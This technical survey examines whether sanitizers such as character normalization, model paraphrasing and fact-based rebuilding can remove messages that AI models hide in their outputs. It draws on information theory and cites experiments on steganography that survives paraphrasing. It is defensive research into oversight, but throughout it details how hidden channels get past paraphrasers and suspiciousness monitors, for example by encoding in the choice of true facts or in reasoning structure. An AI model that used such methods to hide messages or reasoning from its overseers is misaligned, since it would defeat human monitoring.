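The formula assumes that errors scramble the message completely, which is the worst case for the receiver. It therefore underestimates how much survives whenever wrong messages resemble the right one. For example, if each bit of a 30-bit payload has a 10% chance of flipping, the payload arrives intact in 4.2% of trials. The formula gives 1.0 bit, but 15.9 bits survive.

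Roger and Greenblatt also tried adding up the information in each bit separately, as n minus the sum of h(error rate) over all n positions. This is exact when bits fail independently but too low when they fail together. If half the payloads arrive whole and the rest are random, it gives 5.7 bits instead of 14. A third method, which counted how many bits were wrong in each message, overfitted and gave 0.1 bits for 256 random messages. The choice of method barely affected their main result, that paraphrasing left at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A tester with enough samples can calculate both estimates that err low and report the higher one.

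The formula is valid only if n and f are measured over the same unit. Shportko measures n in bits per kilobyte but f as the success rate per sentence, and reports about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after. With both measured per sentence, the formula gives 2.6 bits before and 0.74 after.

### Who should move last

Each of these measures describes one encoder and one decoder. As with watermarks, the amount of a message that gets through sets a lower limit on capacity, apart from sampling error. Failed encoders, however many, don't set an upper limit for an adaptive sender, which changes its method in response to the sanitizer. It could defeat Metere's 128-level coarsening, for example, by hiding the message in the next bit.

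Roger and Greenblatt try to set an upper limit on how much hidden information survives by giving the sender more help than they expect a model to have. Their encoders can run any program and call language models any number of times. The amount of information these encoders get through is an upper limit for models if no model could hide messages better. But Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that advanced models might find methods that people would miss, and their strongest encoders used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the argument is much weaker for the models of 2026.

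In their test, the encoder is fixed before the paraphraser. They reason that a developer could train the paraphraser after freezing the weights of the model it guards, so they leave out encoders that exploit weaknesses of one particular paraphraser. This is fair if the developer retrains the paraphraser against each new model, but it overstates how well a paraphraser works if it stays the same for months while a sender learns by trial which messages get through. Freezing the model's weights doesn't prevent this, because the model can change its encoding method during a conversation, and a person working with it can give it new instructions.

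A sanitizer should be tested against attackers who design their encoders after it is fixed. The tester freezes the sanitizer and gives the attackers its code and settings, but not its secret random numbers. If the builder then repairs a weakness, the attackers get to design new encoders. They also need a real choice of encoding methods. Dimgba and Williams let a sender change methods over four rounds, but only within a fixed list, and 28 of the 48 responses offered just one way to hide bits in synonyms.

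### Checking a claim of "100% removal"

- What fell by 100%? If it was exact recovery, many bits may still get through.
- Could the receiver read the payload before sanitizing, and what score would guessing give? A score well below chance is also a sign of a working channel.
- How many independent trials were there? Metere's main text results, including several figures of 100%, rest on 20 trials per channel. If no whole message gets through in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
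- What is the highest leak consistent with the data, multiplied by the number of positions? A limit of 0.001 bits per position still allows about 3,100 bits in a color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.
- Did the tester run the same sanitizer that users will get? Metere left the language-model rewriter out of the measurements because its output varies and it needs a live model, and argued instead that it must remove more than fixed rules do. Variable output is a reason to run more trials.
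- Did the sanitizer treat every output, or only those that a detector flagged? Dimgba and Williams' rewriter stopped nearly all synonym messages when it ran on everything and almost none behind a cautious detector.
- Did the attackers know how the sanitizer worked, and could they change their encoders after it was final?
- How useful were the outputs that the sanitizer actually changed? Deleting every output also removes 100% of the payloads.

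## What theory says can survive a sanitizer

Information theory can set a limit on what any sender could get past a sanitizer, provided its mathematical model fits the real output. A test shows only what particular senders got through. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003) treated hiding as a contest in which the sender may change the cover by at most D1, and the sanitizer may then change the result by at most D2. For images and sound, both limits usually apply to the average squared change per sample (one pixel value or one measurement of a sound wave).

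In the usual version of the contest, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sanitizer knows the hiding method but not the key, and it chooses its attack after the sender has chosen the method. The hiding capacity is the number of bits per sample that the best sender can deliver reliably against the most damaging attack within the limit.

### The cover as interference

The receiver normally doesn't have the original cover. It sees a picture with a faint message and the sanitizer's damage on top, and has to separate the three. In 1980, Gel'fand and Pinsker found the capacity of channels like this, where the sender knows the interference in advance and the receiver doesn't:

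C = max [ I(U;Y) − I(U;S) ].

Here S is the cover, Y is the sanitized output, and U is a codeword, a pattern the sender chooses to represent the message. The capacity is the information the sanitized output gives about the codeword minus the information the codeword shares with the cover.

The subtraction comes from dividing the codewords into groups. The sender and receiver agree on a long list of codewords and assign a group of them to each message. To send a message, the sender searches that message's group for a codeword that fits the cover fairly well, so the cover needs only a small change. With n samples, each group needs about 2^(n·I(U;S)) codewords to make a good fit likely. The receiver can distinguish about 2^(n·I(U;Y)) codewords in total. Dividing that total by the group size gives the number of possible messages, about 2^(n·[I(U;Y) − I(U;S)]).

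Moulin and O'Sullivan added the two distortion limits and a sanitizer that picks the worst attack. The simplest case to calculate is older. Costa (1983), in *Writing on dirty paper*, assumed that the cover and the added noise both follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with every sample independent of the others. The capacity is then

½ · log₂(1 + D1/D2) bits per sample.

The cover doesn't appear in the formula because the sender knows it. Similarly, a writer who can see the dirt on a sheet of paper can work around it and convey as much as on a clean sheet, even if the reader can't tell dirt from ink.

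A 512-by-512-pixel grayscale image has 262,144 brightness values. If the sender and sanitizer may make equally large changes, the capacity is half a bit per value, or about 131,000 bits. If the sanitizer's limit, D2, is 100 times the sender's limit, D1, the capacity is about 0.0072 bits per value, or about 1,900 bits in total, which is enough for fourteen 128-bit encryption keys.

### Why noise doesn't close the channel

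Random noise tends to cancel out when the receiver adds up many samples, but the message doesn't. Suppose the receiver has the original picture and can subtract it. The sender encodes one bit by raising or lowering 900 pixels by one brightness level each, in a secret pattern. The receiver then adds up the differences according to that pattern. The message contributes 900 to the total, while noise of about 10 levels per pixel contributes about 10 × √900 = 300, so the receiver misreads about one bit in 740. The picture has room for 291 such bits. Better codes approach 1,900 bits, and Costa's result means they can do so even if the receiver doesn't have the original.

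When D2 is much larger than D1, the capacity is roughly 0.72 · D1/D2 bits per sample. Doubling the noise power therefore halves the capacity but never brings it to zero.

Cohen and Lapidoth (2002), in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, proved that Costa's formula gives the capacity when the sanitizer can only add noise that doesn't depend on the output. A sanitizer whose changes can depend on the output can lower the capacity further by shrinking every value toward the average and then adding a smaller amount of noise. For a Gaussian cover, ideal lossy compression does essentially the same thing. Moulin and O'Sullivan likewise found that the best attack is the solution to a lossy compression problem.

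The table applies both results to the 512 by 512 picture, assuming that brightness values have a standard deviation of 50 and that the sender changes each by about one level (D1 = 1). Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures, in decibels, how close an altered image is to the version before the alteration. A higher PSNR means the two are closer.

| Sanitizer's typical change per pixel | D2 | PSNR | Bits left after added noise | Bits left after the best attack |
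|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 1 | 48 dB | 131,000 | 131,000 |
| 3.2 levels | 10 | 38 dB | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 10 levels | 100 | 28 dB | 1,880 | 1,810 |
| 32 levels | 1,000 | 18 dB | 189 | 113 |
| 51 levels | 2,601 | 14 dB | 73 | 0 |

The better attack makes little difference until the picture is badly damaged. According to Cohen and Lapidoth, capacity reaches zero only when D2 is at least (σ + √D1)², where σ is the standard deviation of the cover. With σ = 50 and D1 = 1, that threshold is (50 + 1)² = 2,601, which is enough distortion for the sanitizer to replace the whole picture with flat gray.

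Real covers may hold less than this, because Cohen and Lapidoth also proved that a Gaussian cover with independent samples has the highest capacity for a given variance. In their example, every sample of the cover is either +σ or −σ. The sanitizer moves each value to the nearer of the two, which erases any small change. If D1 and D2 are both 1% of σ², the Gaussian result suggests about 0.5 bits per sample, but this sanitizer leaves at most 0.08. Moving values this way is a numerical form of canonicalization, but it wouldn't work on most photographs, which have many legitimate values.

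For the capacity to be above zero, the distortion limits must also apply to every output separately. If they apply only on average, the capacity is zero, because the sanitizer can destroy a fixed share of outputs completely and leave the rest alone, which stops the sender from making the failure rate arbitrarily low. But this offers little practical protection, since a sender could repeat the message in several outputs and usually get it through.

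### Undetectable senders and missing keys

Costa's sender only has to keep its changes small, so it may still leave statistical traces. Wang and Moulin calculated the capacity for a sender that must also be perfectly undetectable. They kept the Gel'fand–Pinsker expression but allowed only changes that exactly preserve the probability distribution of outputs, a restriction that can lower the capacity but can't raise it.

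In one example, the cover is a string of fair coin flips. Making the message undetectable does not reduce the capacity in this case, because the string still looks like fair coin flips after the sender reverses some of them. If the sender and the sanitizer may each reverse 10% of the positions, the capacity is about 0.14 bits per position, so a cover with 262,144 positions could deliver about 36,000 bits.

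A generative model can hide more because it creates the whole output and has no original to stay close to, so D1 no longer applies. In the coin example, the capacity rises to about 0.53 bits per position, as in any binary symmetric channel with a 10% error rate. For other covers, Wang and Moulin's formula gives the capacity as the mutual information between the output before and after sanitizing, under the attack that minimizes it.

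That minimum is also the size of the output after ideal lossy compression to the same quality. If an ideal compressor needs 20 kilobytes to store a typical picture at acceptable quality, a sender with full control of the picture could in theory get a message of nearly 20 kilobytes through any sanitizer that preserves that quality.

Wang and Moulin assume that the samples are independent, although neighboring pixels and words are not, and that the sanitizer treats each sample separately. They also assume a very long key, because their general method reorders all the samples at random, and specifying the order of 262,144 samples takes about 4.3 million bits. They suggest that a practical system could choose from a smaller set of keys, but it would then be secure only against observers with limited computing power.

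A real detector is usually weaker than one that can spot any statistical difference. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, derived a formula for capacity under any combination of detector and attack, and concluded that the detector affects capacity as much as the noise does. In their model, ordinary processing such as compression can happen before detection, and it may cause an output designed to avoid detection to trigger the detector. A defender could therefore compress outputs before inspecting them, although compression may also erase the traces that the detector needs.

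A hidden message is much easier to disrupt when the sender and receiver share no key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, proved that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. Using a larger cover therefore makes the message more fragile.

For example, suppose the receiver reads a one-bit message by checking whether most of a picture's lowest-order bits are 1s or 0s. Among 262,144 random bits, the number of 1s typically differs from half by about 256. The sender can't make the majority much larger without making the picture look unusual. A sanitizer built to exploit this rule can reverse the message by changing about 256 of the bits, or 0.1%. In a picture four times as large, it would need to change about 512, or 0.05%.

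Li and Craver report that the law also holds for a message of fixed length and for a warden who can only add errors at random. They conclude that an active warden could indefinitely prevent two parties from using a hidden channel to agree on their first key. The law doesn't apply once the parties share a key, which can be anything they both have and the sanitizer's operator doesn't. For example, a person can share a key with a model by putting a password in its prompt, unless the operator also reads prompts.

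Lacking a shared key matters less in some other models. *Relaxing the Gaussian AVC* (2012) considers Gaussian covers with added interference and finds that, if the cover varies enough, a sender can achieve the same rate without shared randomness as with it. The required variance grows as the 3/2 power of the interference.

### How many bits fit in a real image

Squared error measures added noise well but most other sanitizing poorly. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel changes many of its values substantially, yet a viewer sees the same picture. Cropping, rotating and warping also move pixels, and resynthesis replaces fine texture with different texture that looks just as plausible. A sanitizer limited by what viewers notice can therefore change much more than one limited by a small D2, and the Gaussian formulas can overestimate what survives. However, a receiver can undo some of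 this damage, for example by turning a rotated picture back if it can work out the angle.

Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, add that nobody can evaluate the Gel'fand–Pinsker expression for real images, because it requires the true probability distribution of natural images. They instead count the images that are close enough to the original. Each message needs its own version of the image, so the capacity in bits can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of that number.

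A color image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 color values. A PSNR of 42 dB allows a typical change of about two levels per value. If the sender may raise or lower each value by up to two levels, each value has five options and can carry log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, or 456,509 bits for the whole image. Petrov and colleagues built an encoder and decoder that achieved this on a flat gray picture with no sanitizer. Counting every image that meets the PSNR limit gives a somewhat higher capacity, roughly 500,000 bits at 45 dB and 600,000 at 40 dB. Pictures with many pure black or white values can hold less because those values can change in only one direction, but this lowers the capacity by at most one bit per value.

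To include a sanitizer, Petrov and colleagues ask how many of these versions remain different afterward. They study linear transformations, in which every new pixel value is a weighted sum of old ones. These include flips, crops and rotations. Their preferred estimate depends on how much the transformation squeezes the set of possible images in each direction. At 40 dB, it leaves about 98,000 bits after a severe crop and more than 196,000 after fairly strong simulated JPEG compression. They acknowledge that the estimate can be too high or too low, so they also calculate a much more cautious lower bound, at 42 dB:

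| Transformation | Cautious lower bound for a 256 by 256 image |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 602,353 bits |
| Simulated JPEG, three settings | 26,273 to 27,020 bits |
| Rotation by 15 to 45 degrees | 14,676 to 16,502 bits |
| Cropping and rescaling, three settings | 904 to 20,958 bits |

The JPEG figures are less cautious than they look because the simulation leaves out JPEG's rounding step, which discards much of the information. The simulation only reduces the color resolution and drops the finest detail. JPEG also divides an image into frequencies and rounds the strength of each to a multiple of a fixed step. In Petrov and colleagues' example, the steps range from 10 to 121, while the sender's typical change is about 2. Real JPEG at that setting would round most of these changes away unless the sender concentrated them in a few frequencies. The true capacity might still be thousands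 of bits, but this calculation doesn't guarantee it.

The bounds are also for a flat gray picture and one known transformation at a time. A sanitizer that chose a crop at random and then added noise could leave fewer bits. A receiver without the original may also confuse marked versions of different pictures. Petrov and colleagues estimate that avoiding this reduces capacity by at most 10,240 bits, which they consider negligible. That is small compared with 600,000 bits, but more than ten times the 904 bits left by the worst crop.

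Even so, working watermarks fall far short of these estimates. Robust ones typically carry only a few hundred bits. Moulin and O'Sullivan had already found in 2003 that many existing systems operated far below capacity. To find the cause, Petrov and colleagues retrained Video Seal, an open-source neural watermarking model, to mark a single gray picture that nobody would alter, the easiest task they could design. It learned to hide 512 bits, but with 1,024 bits it got about 10% wrong. A much simpler linear model hid 2,048 bits without errors. When they split the picture into 64 tiles and ran Video Seal on each separately, the total reached 32,768 bits. The picture had enough room, so the problem was the network's design or training.

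Chunky Seal, a larger version of Video Seal, hides 1,024 bits in ordinary photographs, four times as many as Video Seal, using an embedder about 90 times larger. After JPEG compression at quality 50 to 80, its decoder read 98.8% of the bits correctly, which leaves about 930 usable bits if the errors are independent. This is about 1% of the 98,000 bits that the preferred estimate allows after a severe crop.

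### Rewriting and the entropy of meaning

A sanitizer that rebuilds its output from a summary of the original has a firmer limit, which follows from the data-processing inequality. This theorem states that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Let W be the payload, M the summary that the sanitizer extracts, and Y the output that it builds from M. If W can influence Y only through M, then

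I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;M) ≤ H(M),

where H(M) is the entropy of the summary, or the average number of bits needed to specify it.

This limit holds for every sender, with or without a key, and requires no model of the cover. It applies only if nothing bypasses the summary and the sender can't influence the sanitizer's random choices. Petrov and colleagues mention a neural compressor that represents a 256 by 256 image as a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each chosen from 1,024 options. Each code holds 10 bits, so the grid holds 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits. A sanitizer that rebuilt every image from these codes alone could let through at most 10,240 hidden bits per image, and would usually let through fewer because the codes also have to describe the picture.

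An ideal paraphraser of text would work out what a passage means, discard the passage, and write a new one from the meaning alone. The original wording could then carry none of the hidden message, so the payload could be no larger than the entropy of the meaning. If the receiver knows the question, only the part of the answer it couldn't predict counts toward this limit. For example, an honest reply to "What is 17 times 23?" has almost no room for a payload, because there is only one correct answer. Real paraphrasers let some of the original wording influence the new text, which is one way a payload can exceed the limit.

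Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, extend Moulin and O'Sullivan's contest to meaning. They treat each meaning as a class of interchangeable forms and put every form in exactly one class, so the entropy of the meanings can't exceed the entropy of the forms. A sanitizer that must preserve meaning exactly can only exchange one form for another in the same class, so it can't alter a message carried by the choice of class. But hiding a message there doesn't always help the sender, because Huo and Xiang show that grouping forms into classes can also reduce capacity by leaving fewer distinct options.

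Natural language doesn't divide this neatly. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same behavior with different degrees of approval. A paraphraser that treats them as interchangeable may change the judgment the author expressed, but if it preserves the difference, it also preserves any bit hidden in the choice of word. The entropy of meaning therefore depends on how much nuance the user needs.

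Over several answers, a model can hide a long message in its choice of which true things to say, and even a perfect paraphraser would leave that choice intact. Suppose a user asks for five reasons to move to a city, and 20 reasons are true and about equally good. The model can choose five of them in 15,504 ways, so its choice can carry 13.9 bits, or 20.8 bits if the order also survives. Sorting the reasons would remove the 6.9 bits carried by their order, but ten such answers could still carry 139 bits, enough for a 128-bit key, without a false statement or an odd phrase. To remove those bits, the sanitizer would have to choose the reasons itself, which means answering the question in the model's place.

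## Sanitizing text

A text sanitizer can change the characters, the wording or the facts. Each level removes more of the sender's choices than the one before, but puts more of the useful content at risk. Suppose a user asks whether delivery trucks can cross the Harbor Street bridge, and a model gives the original answer in the table. The answer also contains a few invisible characters and, in "Harbor", a Cyrillic "а" that looks like a Latin one.

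| Step | Text afterward | Choices removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Happy to help! The Harbor Street bridge was inspected on March 4, and engineers discovered small cracks in two of its nine beams. It is still safe for cars. However, trucks above 12.48 tons should use another route, such as Mill Lane. The bridge opened in 1961. | None |
| Normalize characters | Looks the same | Invisible characters, look-alike letters, odd spaces |
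| Fix synonyms and grammar | Happy to help! Engineers inspected the Harbor Street bridge on March 4 and found small cracks in two of its nine beams. It is still safe for cars. But trucks over 12.48 tons should use another route, such as Mill Lane. The bridge opened in 1961. | "Discovered" or "found", "above" or "over", "however" or "but", passive or active voice |
| Paraphrase | Glad to help. The Harbor Street bridge dates from 1961. On March 4, an inspection turned up minor cracks in two of its nine beams. Cars can still cross safely, but a truck weighing more than 12.48 tons needs a different road, for example Mill Lane. | Most other wording and sentence structure |
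| Paraphrase for the question | Trucks over 12.48 tons should not use the Harbor Street bridge, because an inspection found minor cracks in two of its beams. Mill Lane is an alternative. | The greeting, the dates, the remark about cars |
| Rebuild from facts | Trucks over 12 tons should not use the Harbor Street bridge. Reason: cracked beams. | The extra digits, the choice of alternative road |

The weight limit and the alternative road survive both paraphrases because they look like facts. But if the real limit is "about 12 tons", the sender could have chosen any two digits after the decimal point, and a choice among 100 options can carry 6.6 bits. If four roads are equally good alternatives, naming Mill Lane carries two more bits. Rebuilding the answer from a few facts removes both choices, but the driver no longer gets a suggested route.

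### Characters and spaces

Character normalization deletes characters that a text doesn't need and replaces unusual versions of a character with the standard one. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) tested which rules destroy which hidden messages. They wanted the messages to survive, because they were marking confidential documents so that an AI company could recognize one if a thief uploaded it. They hid identifiers in four ways: unusual kinds of space, invisible characters, Cyrillic look-alike letters, and the word choices of text generated by GPT-2. The table shows the share of identifiers that they could still read in full, out of 100 texts per method.

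| Treatment | Spaces | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters | Word choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC normalization | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Collapsing whitespace | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting invisible formatting characters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Keeping only ASCII | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Removing punctuation and capitals | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
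| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Keeping only ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation, removes all three character-level channels at once, but it also turns "résumé" into "rsum" and deletes every letter of a Russian text. The narrower rules do less damage, but each removes only one channel, so a sanitizer needs several of them. One of these rules is NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that replaces variants of a character with its ordinary form, which also changes x² to x2.

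The order of the rules matters too. When Raz and colleagues combined all four methods in one text, the ASCII rule deleted the unusual spaces instead of replacing them, so neighboring words ran together. Applying NFKC first avoided this by turning the unusual spaces into ordinary ones.

These rules need no language model and always give the same output for the same input, so they need little compute and are easy to test. They fail when the builder overlooks a character, so listing the allowed characters is safer than listing the forbidden ones.

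### Synonyms and grammar

A fixed wording rule always picks the same option, such as "found" instead of "discovered". It removes everything hidden in the choices it covers, but some words that a thesaurus lists as synonyms are not always interchangeable. For example, "job" can usually replace "employment" in "the applicant's employment", but not in "employment law".

Applying grammar rules can also add claims. The original answer about the bridge doesn't identify who inspected it. An active sentence needs a subject, so applying the rule added "engineers", which is only a guess.

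The larger weakness is that a synonym list doesn't cover most word choices, while the GPT-2 texts in Raz and colleagues' tests hid roughly 2.5 to 5 bits in every token.

But such dense schemes are fragile. Removing punctuation and capitals made all the GPT-2 identifiers unreadable. *Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization* reports similar damage from editing about 5% of the words. After those edits, five schemes that hide bits in tokens had error rates of 29% to 49%, counting each missing bit as half an error.

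These averages overstate how reliably light editing removes hidden messages. If the first edit comes halfway through a text, the receiver can still read all the hidden bits before it, so a short message near the beginning might arrive intact even if most of the later bits are wrong.

### Paraphrasing by a model

Raz and colleagues found that a full rewrite by a language model destroyed every identifier, but they counted only complete identifiers and used no error correction. Roger and Greenblatt instead estimated how many bits remained.

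They were concerned that a model might hide its reasoning from the people who supervise it. To show that hidden reasoning could help a model, they gave GPT-3.5 political questions from users who each described a presidential election. The model could work out a user's views only by calculating which election it was. They trained the model to begin its answer with one of 18 harmless introductions, each standing for a different election year. The model then agreed with the user's politics 80% of the time, up from 54% when it answered directly. Random introductions didn't help. A choice among 18 introductions carries only 4.2 bits, so even a very small channel can be useful.

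For the main test, Roger and Greenblatt hid random messages in answers to two sets of questions. One was a sample of 256 instructions from AlpacaEval, many of them open-ended. The other was 254 math problems from AQUA-RAT, which a model can solve by reasoning step by step. They used six encoders:

- Two multi-bit watermarks, which adjusted the token probabilities of Llama 2 7B.
- A prompt to work a six-character code, worth 30 bits, into the answer. Models usually presented it as an acronym or a name.
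- A prompt to state an age from 0 to 63, worth 6 bits.
- A prompt to begin with one of 16 introductions, worth 4 bits.
- A prompt to devise a way of hiding 30 bits.

GPT-4 wrote many of the prompted answers, and the weaker GPT-3.5 rewrote them. With one paraphrasing prompt, GPT-3.5 had to change the wording and format but keep all the information. The other prompt also included the question, and GPT-3.5 had to keep only what was relevant to answering it.

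Several encoders hid multiple bits per answer without noticeably reducing quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them got fewer than 2 bits through, and only the encoders that reduced quality the most got more than 1 bit through. The shortest answers averaged about 750 bytes, so 2 bits per answer corresponds to the paper's headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte.

By comparison, the Llama answers to AlpacaEval contained an average of 783 bits of randomness, roughly the amount a sender with full control of the sampler could have used. Two bits is about 0.3% of that. But none of the prompted encoders tried to hide more than 30 bits, so the experiment doesn't show what a much denser scheme designed to survive paraphrasing could achieve.

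The average also doesn't show that some answers deliver many more bits than others. In one answer, a model hid its six-character code by setting a story in a town called NNOLMH, and the paraphraser kept the name because it looked like part of the story. By the paper's capacity formula, an average of 2 bits from a 30-bit code means that about 8% of answers deliver the whole code.

Roger and Greenblatt tried to stop this by having GPT-3.5 rate how suspicious each answer looked, which caught obvious codes. They then built an encoder that checked its own answers and replaced suspicious ones with clean ones. It avoided the penalty for suspicious answers and still transmitted an average of 2 bits.

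Paraphrasing barely reduced the quality of the math answers, but it lowered the score of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers on AlpacaEval by 8%. The score was how often GPT-4 preferred an answer to a reference answer, and for math it ignored whether the final result was correct. In one card problem, the original answer multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphrase corrected the product to 1/208, but the right answer to the problem was 1/52 if the king comes first. A sanitizer that changes results like this would be hard to use for technical work, even if the score stayed high.

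At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 added 5% to the cost, but it added 50% to the waiting time because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to work poorly for poems and other texts whose exact wording matters.

### When the meaning carries the message

Anwar and colleagues later tested paraphrasing on messages hidden at different levels of a text. Their sender summarized loan applications and hid one bit in each summary to indicate whether the applicant was English or Welsh. A receiver then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality determined the correct decision, while the financial facts alone predicted it about 70% of the time.

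The experiment covered six ways of hiding the bit, with 1,000 summaries for each. Before paraphrasing, the receiver always identified the bit correctly. The milder paraphrasing prompt instructed the model to keep every detail and standardize the style. The stronger one instructed it to disrupt every possible hidden channel while preserving the meaning.

| Hidden choice | Receiver's accuracy, milder prompt | Receiver's accuracy, stronger prompt | Content damaged by stronger prompt |
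|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lowercase | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Neutral summary, or a skeptical one with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| The same facts read favorably or unfavorably | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The two channels carried by meaning survived almost untouched, as expected when a paraphraser tries to preserve meaning.

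Results between 50% and 70% are harder to interpret because they could come from traces of the hidden choice or from the financial facts, which also help predict the decision.

The paraphrasers also handled formatting worse than a simple rule would. Writing all headings in the same case would have completely removed any message hidden in their capitalization, but the milder prompt left that channel untouched and the stronger one may have left traces. The same is true of lists, as long as nothing in the text refers to an item by number. A sanitizer should therefore apply its formatting rules even if a model also rewrites the text, and again afterward in case the model copied something from the original.

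The stronger prompt damaged content in 16% of summaries overall, compared with 3% for the milder one, according to a language model that compared the versions. The stronger prompt changed $11,457 to "more than $11,000" and 12 years to "a decade and a half". In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses, which made them 12 times as high.

The errors also favored accepting applications. Anwar and colleagues gave a model 2,000 summaries with no hidden message, before and after the stronger paraphrase. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications it should have accepted, but fell from 67% to 59% on those it should have rejected, because vague wording had removed high expenses and other reasons for rejecting a loan. Overall accuracy fell by only three percentage points, so a tester who looked at nothing else might have missed the shift toward acceptance.

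These results are consistent with Roger and Greenblatt's finding that up to about 2 bits per answer could remain, since even a channel that survives perfectly in the loan test delivers only one bit per summary. But one bit was enough to tell the receiver which applications to reject. A low rate protects much better against the theft of a 128-bit key than against a yes-or-no signal.

The findings also matter for tests that use paraphrasing to look for hidden reasoning, such as the one Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. The method trains one copy of a model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version, then compares their performance. If the paraphraser leaves the hidden message in place, both copies can learn from it and the test shows no difference.

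### Keeping only what answers the question

A paraphraser that sees the question can leave out true but irrelevant details. If a model states an age of 37 before explaining photosynthesis, a paraphraser told to keep only what answers the question can drop the age and any hidden bits it encodes, whereas one told to keep all the information must keep the age. This removes messages hidden in greetings, asides and unnecessary examples. However, the user loses anything helpful that the question didn't ask for, and the method fails if the sender hides the message in a relevant choice, such as which of several good reasons to give.

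In question-aware paraphrasing, the weaker model might just be answering the question again. Roger and Greenblatt tested this on the math problems by comparing question-aware paraphrasing with four simpler treatments of GPT-4's answers. Two kept GPT-4's final answer and either deleted the reasoning or replaced it with the same stock text every time. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote a new solution. It either got GPT-4's final answer as a hint or worked without it and had that answer substituted at the end. Question-aware paraphrasing scored better than all four and kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, so it was using GPT-4's reasoning.

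The simpler treatments, however, set a firmer limit on hidden messages. The math problems were multiple-choice with five options, so with these treatments the user received only one of five letters from GPT-4. That letter can carry at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits under any encoding. Paraphrasing GPT-4's whole explanation does not guarantee such a limit.

### Rebuilding the text from facts

A builder can apply the same principle to longer texts. One program extracts facts into a form with fixed fields, and another writes a new text from the form without seeing the original. For a loan summary, the fields might be income, expenses and years in the current job. Heading style, word choice and a favorable or skeptical tone would disappear, because the form has no fields for them. The entropy of the completed form limits how much information can get through, as in the calculation for an ideal paraphraser.

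The figures could still carry a message if the sender can misstate them. If the original application is available, the sanitizer can check each figure against it. Otherwise it can round the figures to the precision the user needs, as in the bridge example.

Rebuilding fails if the form includes free text. An extractor asked for "important facts" might copy "limited career progression" from an unfavorable summary, and the hidden bit would survive because it was treated as a fact. Fixed fields avoid this but lose anything the form's designer didn't anticipate, such as an unusual reason to reject the loan. The method therefore suits routine reports much better than essays, advice or explanations, which are often valuable for how they connect facts.

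### Messages designed to survive paraphrasing

Schemes that tolerate a few changed words don't necessarily survive a paraphrase. Qi and colleagues' scheme tolerates such changes, but paraphrasing destroyed its whole message in the comparison reported in *Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography*. Three of the other token-based schemes had bit error rates of 39% to 61%. An earlier scheme that uses meaning lost 27% of its bits, and 11% of the rest were wrong. The paper's own scheme, which hides its message in the meaning of whole sentences, had an error rate of 0.38%.

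That scheme delivers about 0.13 bits per token, or roughly 30 bits per kilobyte at four characters per token. This is ten times Roger and Greenblatt's figure. But the paraphraser in the test was a small model that rewrites sentences, and the sender could freely choose what each sentence was about. A sender answering a specific question would have less freedom, and a paraphraser that was given the question would probably discard many of the sentences.

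*Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) also compared a meaning-based scheme with a token-based one. In tests of 1,000 paraphrased passages, the better version of the meaning-based scheme preserved 84% of its bits in long, ongoing conversations and 92% in opening messages. If errors are independent, that leaves 0.36 to 0.58 usable bits per embedded bit. In a second test, the researchers added error correction to the meaning-based scheme and recovered every 3-bit message from 20 texts, even after paraphrasing up to half of each text. Recovery with the token-based scheme fell quickly once they paraphrased more than 5%. This second test used very few texts, and a sanitizer would normally paraphrase the whole text.

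A sender can also hide messages in patterns of high-level reasoning steps instead of particular words, as Zhou and May (2026) did in *Conceptual Steganography*. Across four families of models and two kinds of problem, these messages survived strong paraphrasing better than messages hidden in keywords, and the reasoning remained as useful as before. When Zhou and May told the paraphraser about the strategy, it blocked much of the hidden communication. A general instruction to remove hidden messages may therefore be much less effective than one that names the choices to standardize, but the sanitizer's builder has to know those choices.

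Tests of fixed schemes may also understate the risk. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that AI agents can regain some hidden communication through repeated exchanges, even when a paraphraser rewrites every message.

### Can a weaker model do the rewriting?

A powerful model might paraphrase well, but it might also recognize a hidden message and preserve it in new words. A copy of the sender would be especially risky. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend paraphrasing with a model too weak to read or write the hidden message. Such a model can't deliberately preserve the message, but it can still pass it on by accident, as one did with the name NNOLMH.

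Their math results suggest that this can work when the gap between the models is modest, since GPT-3.5 preserved nearly all the value of GPT-4's explanations. They couldn't make the same comparison on AlpacaEval because the two models' scores were too close. They warn that performance might fall too far if the sender becomes much more capable than the best model that can't hide messages.

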